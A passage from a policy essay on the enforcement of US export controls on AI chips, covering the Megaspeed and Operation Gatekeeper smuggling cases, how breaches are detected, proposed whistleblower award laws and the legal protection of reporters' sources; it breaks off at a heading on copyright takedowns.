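On 1 December, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that US authorities had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in smuggling investigations. The attorney general said Nvidia was not a target, and Nvidia said it cooperates with all government requests (AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026). Reuters also found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, far more than the shipments the Times had traced, though not all of that hardware was necessarily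 delivered.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, senators of both parties questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every related document. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify chip sales to China. Two days before the hearing, he had told lawmakers that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with Alice Huang.

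### Detecting a breach and holding the checker to account

Officials found Megaspeed before reporters did. The departments' claim of "proactive monitoring" is vague, and they made it while under public criticism, but the New York Times independently reported the official visit in September 2024, which took place eleven months before its reporters first heard of the company. The story's most suggestive detail, the boxed chips, also came from that visit. Megaspeed therefore counts against the argument that enforcement depends on outsiders to detect breaches that officials miss.

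Megaspeed's purchases were also less hidden than the argument assumes, since anyone with a subscription could get the import records. Those records could not show who controlled the buyer, who used the chips or whether any chips reached China, and neither reporters nor officials have publicly settled those questions.

The outsiders did more to hold enforcement officials to account. Bloomberg tested the figures that Nvidia had given the government, and the Times revealed that a lawyer for the supplier under scrutiny had contacted the agents. Officials are unlikely to publish such evidence about themselves.

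In November 2026, former officials made a broader allegation in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), saying that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, and that frustrated investigators had begun sending cases to the FBI. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce", as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

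Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). Former employees may have grievances, and a case can stall because the evidence is thin. Senators could check much of this by asking the FBI which cases it received from Commerce agents and when. Until someone does, the interference remains an allegation by several insiders. The Justice Department's six investigations are evidence that at least some cases went ahead.

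The first Times story, published in October, drew a response from Congress but had no visible effect on enforcement. Four days after it appeared, Senator Tom Cotton cited it in a letter asking Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed (Cotton (2025)). Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024, and according to a later Times account, the Justice Department had already asked it to pause. The imports that Bloomberg found arrived the month after the October story.

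The response in November 2026 was much larger. Eight days after the Times reported the paused inquiry, the two departments published a timeline of a case they would not normally discuss. The White House said Lutnick would testify too, on 17 December according to CBS News. But the personal relationship and the spying allegation probably drew more attention than the trade records. Warren complained at the hearing that the main questions were not about Huang's private life. The subpoenas may also have come from criminal investigations that would have reached that stage anyway.

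Nvidia's own explanations conflict on this point. In about August 2026, Teter told a White House official that the company had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. His account would be direct evidence that publicity works, but the government dates the block on sales to June 2025, four months before the first Times story.

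Published reports can also make it harder for a company to plead ignorance. In March 2026, Warren and a Republican colleague, Jim Banks, wrote to Lutnick about Huang's earlier statements that there was no evidence of diversion. They argued that the statements "were contradicted by reporting available at the time", as Nellis reported for Reuters. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding unfavorable information, does not protect a company from liability. A seller that ignores a news story about its customer may therefore face legal risk, even if no official acts on the story.

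### A case that agents built themselves

Investigators in Operation Gatekeeper got from suspicion to arrests without help from the press. BIS agents detained one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, after Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu bought servers from Lenovo and told the company the end user was in Thailand. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that the company took part. After agents detained the shipment, the buyers switched to warehouses around New York.

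On 10 May the agents "received information" about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they went there, one of them undercover, and saw workers covering Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. BIS removed the chips, and the buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. The team came on 27 May, and the network paid the ransom into a government-controlled account. Agents were waiting the next day when three lorries came for the chips.

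Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors charged two other men, who have pleaded not guilty.

Even here, the agents had help from people outside government. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the information sent on 10 May, in the court papers or elsewhere. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a person had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". An employee of one defendant's company also cooperated after agents approached them, and Fox recorded that the employee was not doing so for money or leniency. The agents could detain goods, work undercover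 and run a fake ransom, which no reporter could do, but they still needed people with inside knowledge.

### Who raised the alarm first

The table sorts eight publicly known cases by who first raised the alarm, as far as the public evidence allows. The cases include a finding from Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) and an alleged smuggling scheme that Gerut described from the defendants' text messages.

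| Case | Who first raised the alarm | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Officials, by their own account | Criminal investigation, no charges reported by 11 November 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Officials, later helped by a tip from an unknown source | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
| Scheme described in text messages | Unclear | Allegations |
| Super Micro servers sent to China | Unclear, though reporters wrote about official inquiries early on | Alleged diversion; prosecutors have asked Nvidia for information |
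| TSMC-made processor in a Huawei card | Outsiders (TechInsights) | TSMC reportedly stopped supplying one customer, which denies dealing with Huawei |
| RiCloud and Aivres | Outsiders (reporters and C4ADS) | US authorities have not accused RiCloud |
| INF Tech's access to chips in Jakarta | Outsiders (Wall Street Journal) | Lawyers called it legal at the time |
| Chips at blacklisted universities | Outsiders (Yang) | A purchase does not show when the chips were imported |

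Outsiders raised the alarm first in four of the eight cases, but they don't necessarily find half of all breaches. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. The sample is also far from random, because reporters publish when they find something, while officials usually say nothing until they bring charges. The table therefore probably leaves out many official cases. On the other hand, prosecutors rarely name their sources, so some cases that look official may have begun with an insider. Some of the outsiders' findings may also not be breaches. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing the total number of breaches, including those that remain hidden.

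### Whistleblowers and open sources in treaty verification

Researchers designing checks for possible international AI agreements have had to decide how much to rely on outsiders. The most detailed attempt is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It examines how one state could check whether another is following rules on large-scale AI computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months, even if that other state is determined to cheat.

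One proposal for verifying compliance has six largely independent layers. Each could verify compliance on its own if fully built, so if one layer failed, the others could still work. The on-chip layer uses security features inside the chips. Two off-chip layers use equipment attached to the chips, one to tap the data passing between them and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

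Whistleblower programmes are thus one of the six layers, and states could set them up soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers, by contrast, would remain open to evasion until researchers solve several hard problems. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six layers, which fits the known limits of satellite images.

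This ranking is only partly useful for export controls. Many smuggling schemes are too small for these layers. Gatekeeper's 7,000 chips were meant for more than one buyer, and an importer with a few hundred chips would fall below the paper's threshold. The paper's whistleblowers also report privately, under a narrow remit, to a verifier who wants to know the answer, and the design has no role for journalists. If the reports about Commerce are true, its leaders did not want some answers, and a whistleblower who could report only to Commerce would not help much.

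### How much a second layer adds

The value of outside investigators depends on how good officials are at finding violations and on whether the two groups find different violations. The figures below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose officials detect 40 percent of breaches and outsiders detect 30 percent, and outsiders are equally likely to detect a breach whether or not officials do. Outsiders then catch 30 percent of the 60 percent that officials miss. This adds 18 percentage points, so together they detect 58 percent.

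If experienced agents leave and the officials' catch rate halves from 40 to 20 percent, officials miss 80 percent. Outsiders catch 30 percent of that, or 24 points, which brings the total to 44 percent. The outsiders' contribution rises from 18 to 24 points, which makes up only 6 of the 20 points that the officials lost.

The calculation fails if outsiders learn about breaches from officials. Officials have already detected any case they leak, so reporting it adds nothing to the total number detected. In the middle row of the next table, outsiders find 15 percent of breaches through their own work and get the rest of their stories from leaks.

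| Source of outsiders' findings | Total if officials detect 40% | Total if officials detect 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All their own work (30% of breaches) | 58% (outsiders add 18 points) | 44% (add 24) |
| Partly their own work (15%), the rest leaks | 49% (add 9) | 32% (add 12) |
| All leaks | 40% (add 0) | 20% (add 0) |

Outsiders who rely wholly on leaks add nothing whether officials are strong or weak, although according to the dependence argument they matter most when officials are weak. Megaspeed belongs somewhere near the middle row, since the reporters got the shipping records themselves but learned about the inspection from people familiar with it. Officials' and reporters' findings can also overlap without leaks, because both groups notice large deals that leave a paper trail and both can miss a crate of chips labelled "adapters".

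Enforcement also depends on whether officials act on the breaches they detect. Suppose they detect 40 percent of breaches and act on half of those, so 20 percent of all breaches have consequences. If press coverage pushes them to act on three-quarters instead, the figure rises to 30 percent, even if every story came from an official's leak and revealed no new breaches. Leaked stories could therefore matter a great deal where officials are failing to act on known cases. However, these stories depend on officials who are willing to talk, and prosecutors can subpoena reporters to identify them.

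### Whether publicity helps the suspects

Publicity can warn suspects, who may then destroy evidence or move their stock. When The Wire China emailed Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, about its links to the Gatekeeper buyers, Shengda did not reply, but its English website and the website of a related Hong Kong company went offline. The journalists had an archived copy of the Hong Kong site. Asking for comment is part of fair reporting but sometimes alerts a suspect, so reporters have good reason to save the evidence first.

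Gatekeeper is also the best example of the harm early publicity could have done. The ransom trick worked because the buyers thought their chips had been stolen. A news story about a raid on the New Jersey warehouse in mid-May 2025 would probably have ended the trick, and agents might never have received the $1 million or identified the people who came to inspect the goods. A story that exposed the cooperating employee could have done even more harm.

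The government itself alerted Megaspeed to its investigation. BIS agents had interviewed the company's chief executive four months before the first Times story, and Nvidia had been answering questions since May. Megaspeed would have learned from the newspaper only how much the officials suspected.

In these cases, the reported damage to prosecutions did not come from press reports. Such reports could in principle do harm, because jurors may read them and witnesses may adapt their accounts. Before the Gatekeeper trial, however, former prosecutors told Bloomberg Tax that the government's mixed messages could complicate its case (*Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*). President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the day the Justice Department revealed the smuggling charges, many of which concerned that model. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise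 such cases, suggested that prosecutors might need a licensing officer to explain the rules to the jury. In the Megaspeed case, some officials feared that a lawyer's emails would taint the evidence.

Reporting may still do harm that never becomes public, because agents rarely explain why a suspect disappeared, and a prosecutor who drops a case because of a news story has little reason to say so. The risk is greatest during an undercover operation, and a reporter who learns of one can delay the story without giving it up. The risk is much smaller once a case has stalled. If the former officials who spoke to CBS News are right that dozens of inquiries stalled in 2025, secrecy was not protecting those investigations, and it benefited the suspects.

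## Whistleblowers and reporters' confidential sources

In May 2025 someone told BIS about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. In late 2026 former Commerce officials told CBS News that smuggling inquiries had stalled. American law treats people who inform agencies very differently from people who inform reporters. An employee who reports a breach to an agency may have a legal claim if the employer retaliates, depending on the state and the company. An employee of a private firm who tells a reporter usually has no such claim and relies on the reporter to keep their name secret. Reporters can often refuse to name a source in state court, but export cases go to federal court, where the right to refuse is much weaker.

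### Reporting a breach today

Anyone can send BIS a tip, but the agency has no programme to reward tips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, has no section on whistleblowers, so an employee who loses a job over a tip has to look for protection in another law.

California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state or federal law to a government agency or a supervisor. Nvidia and Super Micro both have their headquarters in California, so a salesperson at either would be fairly well covered. Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, ran his business in Houston. Texas courts protect private employees fired for refusing to commit a crime, but generally not those fired for reporting one. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which might include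 hiding illegal sales from investors, but small freight forwarders are rarely listed.

An insider's best evidence is usually an invoice or a customer list, and an employer can call either one a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an American official, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials or journalists, and it doesn't protect someone who broke into a computer system to get the file.

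The Treasury pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations through a programme at its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and BIS has encouraged people to use it for export cases. The programme suits those cases poorly, according to *Issue Brief*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has recommended a separate BIS programme. FinCEN can pay only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, and a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count. Someone whose tip led only to Applied Materials' $252 million settlement with BIS would have received nothing. Some chip cases could still qualify, since smugglers who hide the source of their payments may also be laundering money.

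Recent AI laws give little protection to people who report violations in the chip trade. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who handle safety risks at developers of the largest models when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering reports of any breach of federal law in the development or use of AI. It might protect an engineer who reported that her company trained its models on smuggled servers, but probably not a warehouse worker who relabelled the crates and reported it.

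A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the Act. The protection could cover an engineer in Paris who reported that their employer had concealed a training run above 10²⁵ operations. A breach of American export rules is not a breach of EU law, so a colleague who reported a shipment of Nvidia servers to Shenzhen would have to show that it also broke EU law in one of the listed fields.

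### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would amend the 2018 export law to create a whistleblower programme modelled on one that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has run since 2011. The Senate has passed a version of the bill, which is printed in the Congressional Record for 20 May 2026.

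Any individual, including a foreigner, can be a whistleblower under the Act, except federal employees acting within the scope of their duties and people on three government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties. Companies do not qualify, so TechInsights, which identified the TSMC-made processor in a Huawei card, could not claim an award in its own name.

The tip must be "original information", a term with four conditions:

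1. It comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis.
2. The Secretary of Commerce does not already know it from another source.
3. It does not come exclusively from a court case, a government report or the news, unless the whistleblower was the source of the allegation.
4. The whistleblower volunteers it before any official asks.

The word "analysis" matters for independent investigators because a researcher who never worked in the chip trade could qualify by matching customs records with a company registry. But if she published her findings before reporting them, the Secretary could learn of the breach from the press, and her later report might fail the second condition.

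Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it is. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, although the Secretary could require a name before paying an award. If the report led to a fine, the award would be between 10 and 30 percent of the amount the government collects. Compliance officers and internal auditors normally couldn't claim an award for what they learn in those jobs. One exception would apply if they had raised the matter inside the company at least 120 days earlier.

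Whistleblowers could sue an employer in federal court for firing, demoting or harassing them. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The time limit for suing is six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts.

The Commerce Department must keep secret any information that could identify the whistleblower, and that information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But the government may have to reveal it to a defendant in a public proceeding, and prosecutors can show it to a grand jury or to potential witnesses. The Secretary can also share it with foreign police under whatever assurances of confidentiality the Secretary considers appropriate.

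A second version comes from Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican who sponsors the House bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026) is stronger for whistleblowers on most points.

| Question | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must Commerce pay? | It "may" pay, whatever the size of the fine | It "shall" pay if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| What if Commerce already knows? | No award | Award still possible if the whistleblower was the original source |
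| Is an employee who told only the employer protected from retaliation? | Unclear | Yes |
| May an employer obstruct contact with Commerce? | Not addressed | No |
| Must the whistleblower swear to the information? | Yes, under penalty of perjury, to get an award | Not required |
| Can people on the Entity List qualify? | No | Yes, unless they are on one of the other two lists |
| Does the programme cover earlier breaches? | Not addressed | Yes, if the report comes after enactment |

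The Senate text leaves unclear whether it protects employees who report only to their employer. It forbids retaliation against a whistleblower for reporting to an employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Secretary. The SEC's statute has a similar definition, and in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that it excluded an employee who had complained only to his bosses. Kean's version explicitly protects employees even if they never made a report to Commerce.

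The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent. It reached the House on 21 May, and the leadership held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket. Kean's companion bill had already cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) reports that on the same day the committee voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill giving the government ten years to bring an export case. The limit for civil penalties is now five years, so the change would keep an insider's older evidence useful for longer.

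On 18 June Kean filed his text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House approved the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Filing the amendment did not guarantee its inclusion, because the House Rules Committee had set a structured rule, under which members can offer only the amendments the committee selects. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. As of 6 December 2026, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act was not law.

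### What an award would be worth

Under the Act, an insider whose tip led to the $252 million Applied Materials settlement would have received between $25.2 million and $75.6 million. Two people who reported jointly would have split the award equally under the Senate text. A tip that led to Cadence's $95 million payment to BIS would have earned $9.5 million to $28.5 million. Neither case is known to have started with a tip.

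BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, so an award could in theory reach 60 percent of the value of the illegal goods. But export penalties in a typical year are modest. IAPS puts the median annual total since fiscal 2011 at $29 million, with a minimum of $2.4 million. If one person's tip had led to every penalty in the median year, the award would have been between $2.9 million and $8.7 million. These totals include criminal fines, which IAPS warns may not go into the fund that pays the awards.

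A whistleblower may also receive nothing because the award is a share of what the government collects, and it may never collect a large fine from a front company with a rented office. Both versions of the Act list forfeitures among the outcomes the programme should reward, but the clauses that set the awards cover only fines. The person who told BIS about the New Jersey warehouse might therefore have received nothing for the chips that agents seized.

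### The SEC's record

*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) illustrates the SEC's whistleblower programme with the Merrill Lynch case. The brokerage had used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. After insiders reported it, Merrill paid $415 million in 2016. In 2018 the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a total of $83 million, 20 percent of that sum.

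The SEC has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Since awards are between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties, Grunewald infers that whistleblowers helped with cases that brought $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. IAPS puts the penalties at over $6 billion during the past decade. The two figures must cover different periods or kinds of penalty, since $2.2 billion is 37 percent of $6 billion and the legal maximum is 30 percent. Neither figure separates out cases the SEC would have brought without whistleblowers.

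Grunewald says the programme's effect on lawbreaking is "understudied", though existing research suggests that it has reduced fraud in financial reporting, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. The record supports the claim that large awards bring in usable evidence. It is weaker evidence that they would reduce chip smuggling, because companies that commit securities fraud usually have American assets and many chip resellers do not.

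Some tips may also come without an award. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS. An award would matter more to people who know about a breach but would lose their careers by reporting it.

#### False tips and bypassed compliance offices

Exporters worry that the prospect of awards worth millions of dollars will lead people to file false or exaggerated reports. The SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, over 14,000 of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 people that year. Excluding those two people's tips, that is roughly one award for every 200 tips, although most of the awards relate to earlier tips.

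The Act lets Commerce ban people who repeatedly send tips that are not credible, which would have removed most of the SEC's surplus tips. BIS has far fewer staff than the SEC. If it received a tenth of the SEC's remaining volume, about 1,000 tips a year, it would have to assess about 20 a week to meet the 60-day deadline. IAPS argues that insiders' tips would be better than BIS's existing leads because they come with documents and context. That seems likely for tips from shipping clerks, but less likely for tips from rivals who want a competitor investigated.

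Another worry is that employees will go to the government before telling their own compliance office. In fiscal 2021, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers had first tried to report internally, according to IAPS. The SEC encourages internal reporting by paying whistleblowers even when their company then reports itself. The Senate text has no equivalent rule, so an employee who alerted her company could lose her award if the company told BIS first, because the Secretary would already know. Kean's exception for the original source appears to solve this problem.

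A few objections are weaker. People might stage violations to collect the reward, but Grunewald points out that a $10 million penalty would earn the conspirators at most $3 million. Someone could profit by tricking an employer into a breach, though he knows of no such case in other programmes. BIS might also pursue fines to raise money. The Senate text allows the agency to spend leftover funds on enforcement, and Kean's would let the fund keep at least $100 million, equal to more than 40 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. IAPS would limit the fund to awards and the programme's core costs, which would remove most of that incentive.

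#### When the agency does not act

Whistleblowers can receive an award only if there is a fine, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to seek a fine. Former officials have alleged that the department's leaders impeded smuggling inquiries. If that is true, the Act would send tips to the people who impeded those inquiries.

The 60-day deadline would help only a little, because neither version gives a whistleblower a way to enforce it. Neither version allows an appeal against a refusal to pay, though the SEC's programme does. Commerce must send regular updates but can leave out sensitive information. Under the Senate text, that includes whether an investigation exists, so a whistleblower might not learn that a case had stopped.

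Whistleblowers would have less incentive to report breaches if officials failed to act on good cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach deserves a $10 million fine and the award would be 20 percent, or $2 million. If a clerk with genuine invoices has a one in five chance of an award, the tip is worth $400,000 on average. If officials shelve half of all good cases, that value falls to $200,000, while the clerk's risk of losing a job stays the same.

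Grunewald suggests bypassing the agency with a version of the False Claims Act for export controls. The act, a law against defrauding the government, lets a private person sue the wrongdoer and keep part of the money. Such suits brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under it in 2022. A version for export controls would not need the Secretary's approval to begin. Courts might strike it down, because a federal judge in Florida ruled these suits unconstitutional in 2024, though the government urged an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

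### Talking to a reporter

The Act protects reports to an employer, a law enforcement agency or the Secretary, and testimony in the resulting case. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and neither do the California and Sarbanes-Oxley provisions. The trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers, and the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. In most of the United States, a company that finds out which clerk gave the New York Times a shipping contract can therefore fire the clerk and sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

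One reason for the difference is that an official who receives a false accusation can check it quietly, whereas a newspaper can damage an innocent company in a day. Another is that confidentiality agreements protect legitimate secrets. But this reasoning depends on the official checking the accusation. The EU directive addresses this by protecting people who go public if they reported through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they had good reason to think that the authorities would not deal with the breach. A similar American rule would cover a clerk whose tip BIS had ignored.

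Federal employees have more protection than private ones. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers public disclosures of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from overnight flights. Only an agency regulation had forbidden the disclosure, and the court held that a regulation could not remove the act's protection.

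### Keeping the name secret

About 40 states and the District of Columbia have shield laws, which let reporters refuse to identify sources in some or all cases. California's is in its constitution. These laws do not bind a federal grand jury, and export-control crimes are federal.

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse a reporter from testifying before a grand jury about a crime. Lower federal courts have since given reporters a qualified privilege in some cases, but their tests vary by region. The PRESS Act would have created a federal shield law for reporters. The House passed it without opposition in January 2024, but Senator Tom Cotton blocked it that December. Ten months later, in his letter to Lutnick, Cotton relied on the New York Times's Megaspeed story, which used unnamed sources.

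The Justice Department's rules are the main federal restraint on prosecutors. A 2022 rule barred them, with narrow exceptions, from seizing reporters' records or forcing them to testify about newsgathering. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew it in April 2025. The current rules allow subpoenas with senior approval, but prosecutors must first try to get the information elsewhere. By their terms, the rules create no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a future attorney general can change them.

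#### The subpoenas of 2026

The Justice Department has used its wider powers. In January 2026 the FBI searched a Washington Post journalist's home and seized her devices. Prosecutors later issued grand jury subpoenas to reporters at the Post and the Wall Street Journal, then withdrew them, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026).

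The best-documented dispute followed New York Times reports on 8 and 9 July that the Secret Service had urged President Trump to fly home from Turkey on an older Air Force One because the new one, a gift from Qatar, lacked some security features. The reports cited anonymous sources. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reported that the government issued subpoenas on 10 July. They demanded that three Times reporters testify about their sources.

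Prosecutors also sought phone records of several Times journalists and some of their relatives, including one reporter's mother. Two of the subpoenas covered records going back to 1 January, six months before the articles. The newspaper argued that prosecutors might really have been searching more broadly for its journalists' sources, according to *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). The Justice Department replied that it was pursuing leakers of classified information, not reporters, and that it had followed its rules.

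Judge Arun Subramanian disagreed at a hearing on 23 July. "Subpoenas are the last step, not the first step," he told the government's lawyers, who withdrew the subpoenas that day. He said he would otherwise have granted the newspaper's request to reject them. Two days later, Deese (2026) reported in *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* that the judge had ordered prosecutors to produce internal communications and that Trump had defended the leak investigation.

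The Times won, but the result gives other reporters limited protection. A withdrawal sets no precedent, and the judge objected that prosecutors had moved too fast. A department that spent two months interviewing officials before it subpoenaed a reporter might satisfy the same judge. The newspaper could also fight the subpoenas because its lawyers knew about them. A phone company may hand over a customer's records before the customer hears of the demand.

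None of the Times subpoenas concerned chips, but chip reporting is at risk because it uses similar sources. The first Megaspeed story also relied on anonymous officials. A source who handed over a customs record from a commercial database would be in much less danger than an official who described an inspection.

#### A subpoena from a private person

People outside government can also demand that reporters identify their sources. In 2017, Catherine Herridge reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation into whether Yanping Chen, a scientist who ran an online school in Virginia, had concealed past service in the Chinese military. Prosecutors never charged Chen. She sued the FBI and the Justice Department under the Privacy Act, which restricts what the government may reveal about individuals, and subpoenaed Herridge in 2022 to learn who had leaked the information.

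Herridge refused, and a judge fined her $800 a day for contempt. Stern (2026), in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, reports that a judge suspended the fine in August and returned the $14,400 she had paid. The Supreme Court could decide as early as December whether to hear her case. If it declines, the fine resumes, and she could eventually go to jail.

Stern, who works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, notes that Chen might win as little as $1,000, and argues that a private claim should not outweigh confidentiality. Chen also has a strong argument. If officials leaked her file unlawfully, she can't easily prove it without knowing who they were, and a complete shield would make the Privacy Act hard to enforce against leakers. Chip reporting puts people in the same position, because officials speaking anonymously often describe a suspect long before anyone brings charges,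 and sometimes no charges are ever brought.

### A technician in Malaysia

A technician at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, might learn from access logs that a company headquartered in China uses most of the site's H200s, although the owner told the American supplier that the customer was local. She would have evidence that shipping records and satellite images can't provide.

She can send the logs to BIS today, but she has no prospect of payment unless the case also involves money laundering or sanctions and the Treasury or the Justice Department acts. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would make her eligible for payment even though she is a foreigner, and she could report through a lawyer without giving her name. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), published on whistleblower.law by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says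 the bill would also give certain foreign informants rights against retaliation.

The Act's ban on retaliation probably would not protect the technician. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and neither version of the Act extends the ban to employers abroad. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the SEC statute's ban on retaliation did not protect a Taiwanese man who worked for Siemens in China. The technician could therefore win millions of dollars but have no remedy in an American court if her employer fired her.

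Her award is also uncertain. If the owner deceived the American supplier, the supplier may have lacked the "knowledge" that makes the sale illegal. BIS could cut the Malaysian company off from American technology, but that would bring in no money for an award, and a fine would be hard to collect unless the company had assets in the United States.

Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 covers reports of improper conduct to a Malaysian enforcement agency, but not reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or a journalist. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required advance notice of any export of American AI chips. A whistleblower who saw the owner of such chips packing them for shipment to Shenzhen could report a suspected Malaysian offence and would probably be protected. Renting the chips to a Chinese customer over the internet involves no export from Malaysia, so a whistleblower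 would probably have no offence to report to a Malaysian agency.

She could speak to a foreign reporter instead, but should probably contact BIS first, because under the Senate text she could lose the award over a published story. Anonymity may not protect her either way. If only three people can open the logs, her employer will have few suspects, and Commerce could share her information with Malaysian police.

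### An agent at the Commerce Department

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects a BIS agent who believes that a superior has stopped a good case for improper reasons. The agent can go to the department's inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against civil servants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would not help the agent, since it excludes federal employees acting within the scope of their duties.

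The first and last of those routes depend on officials whom the president can remove. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and the head of the Office of Special Counsel the following month. An agent can send the case to the FBI, as CBS News says some did. This keeps the evidence within law enforcement and may restart the investigation, but it does not expose the superior.

Speaking to a reporter is riskier, and the risk depends heavily on what the agent reveals. The 2018 export law restricts the release of licence applications and evidence from investigations. Because this restriction is in a statute, the air marshal's defence would probably fail for an agent who handed over the case file. An agent who said only that a superior had ordered the team to stop, and gave no evidence from the investigation, would have a better argument that the disclosure concerned an abuse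 of authority. Prosecutors could still subpoena the reporter to identify the agent.

Congress is the safest place to take the file itself. Committees can demand export records from Commerce, and a federal employee may give a committee unclassified information without the department's permission. The public might still not see the evidence, because the 2018 law bars a committee from disclosing confidential export information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

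## Copyright takedowns and how they can be abused

Investigators usually publish on platforms that other companies own. In the United States, a copyright complaint is often the easiest way to get a video or article removed from such a platform, because no judge has to approve it. Investigations are vulnerable to these complaints because they often reproduce other people's work as evidence, such as a company's promotional video, a leaked email or a news clip.

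### Section 512 step by step

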